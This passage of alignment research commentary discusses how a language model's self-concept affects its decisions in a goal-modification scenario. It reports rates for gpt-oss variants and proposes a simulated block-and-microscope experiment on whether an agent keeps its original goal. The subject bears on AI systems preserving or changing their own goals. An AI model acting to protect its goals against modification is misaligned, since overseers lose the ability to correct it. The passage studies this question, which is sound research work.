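*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) comes closer to addressing a question that *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* leaves open, about a robot that discovers it is a program spread across a server farm. In a scenario about modifying its goal, the ordinary version of OpenAI's gpt-oss reached a decision in 14% of trials, compared with 78% for a version with a self-concept based on its weights and 52% for one with a self-concept based on a single running instance. A model's account of what it is can evidently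 affect its choices. But the experiment compared versions with different self-concepts rather than observing one agent change its self-concept during a task.

A direct test could use a simulated world in which an agent learns to collect blocks that seem to be basic objects. The agent would then get a microscope and discover that each block is an arrangement of smaller tiles, which it can take apart and rebuild. Researchers could see whether it kept collecting blocks, pursued whatever now produced the old pattern of activity, or lost interest. They could also offer it blocks with one unusual tile, as a counterpart to carbon-14. They would have to withhold rewards once the agent had the microscope, because further training could teach it which of these to do.
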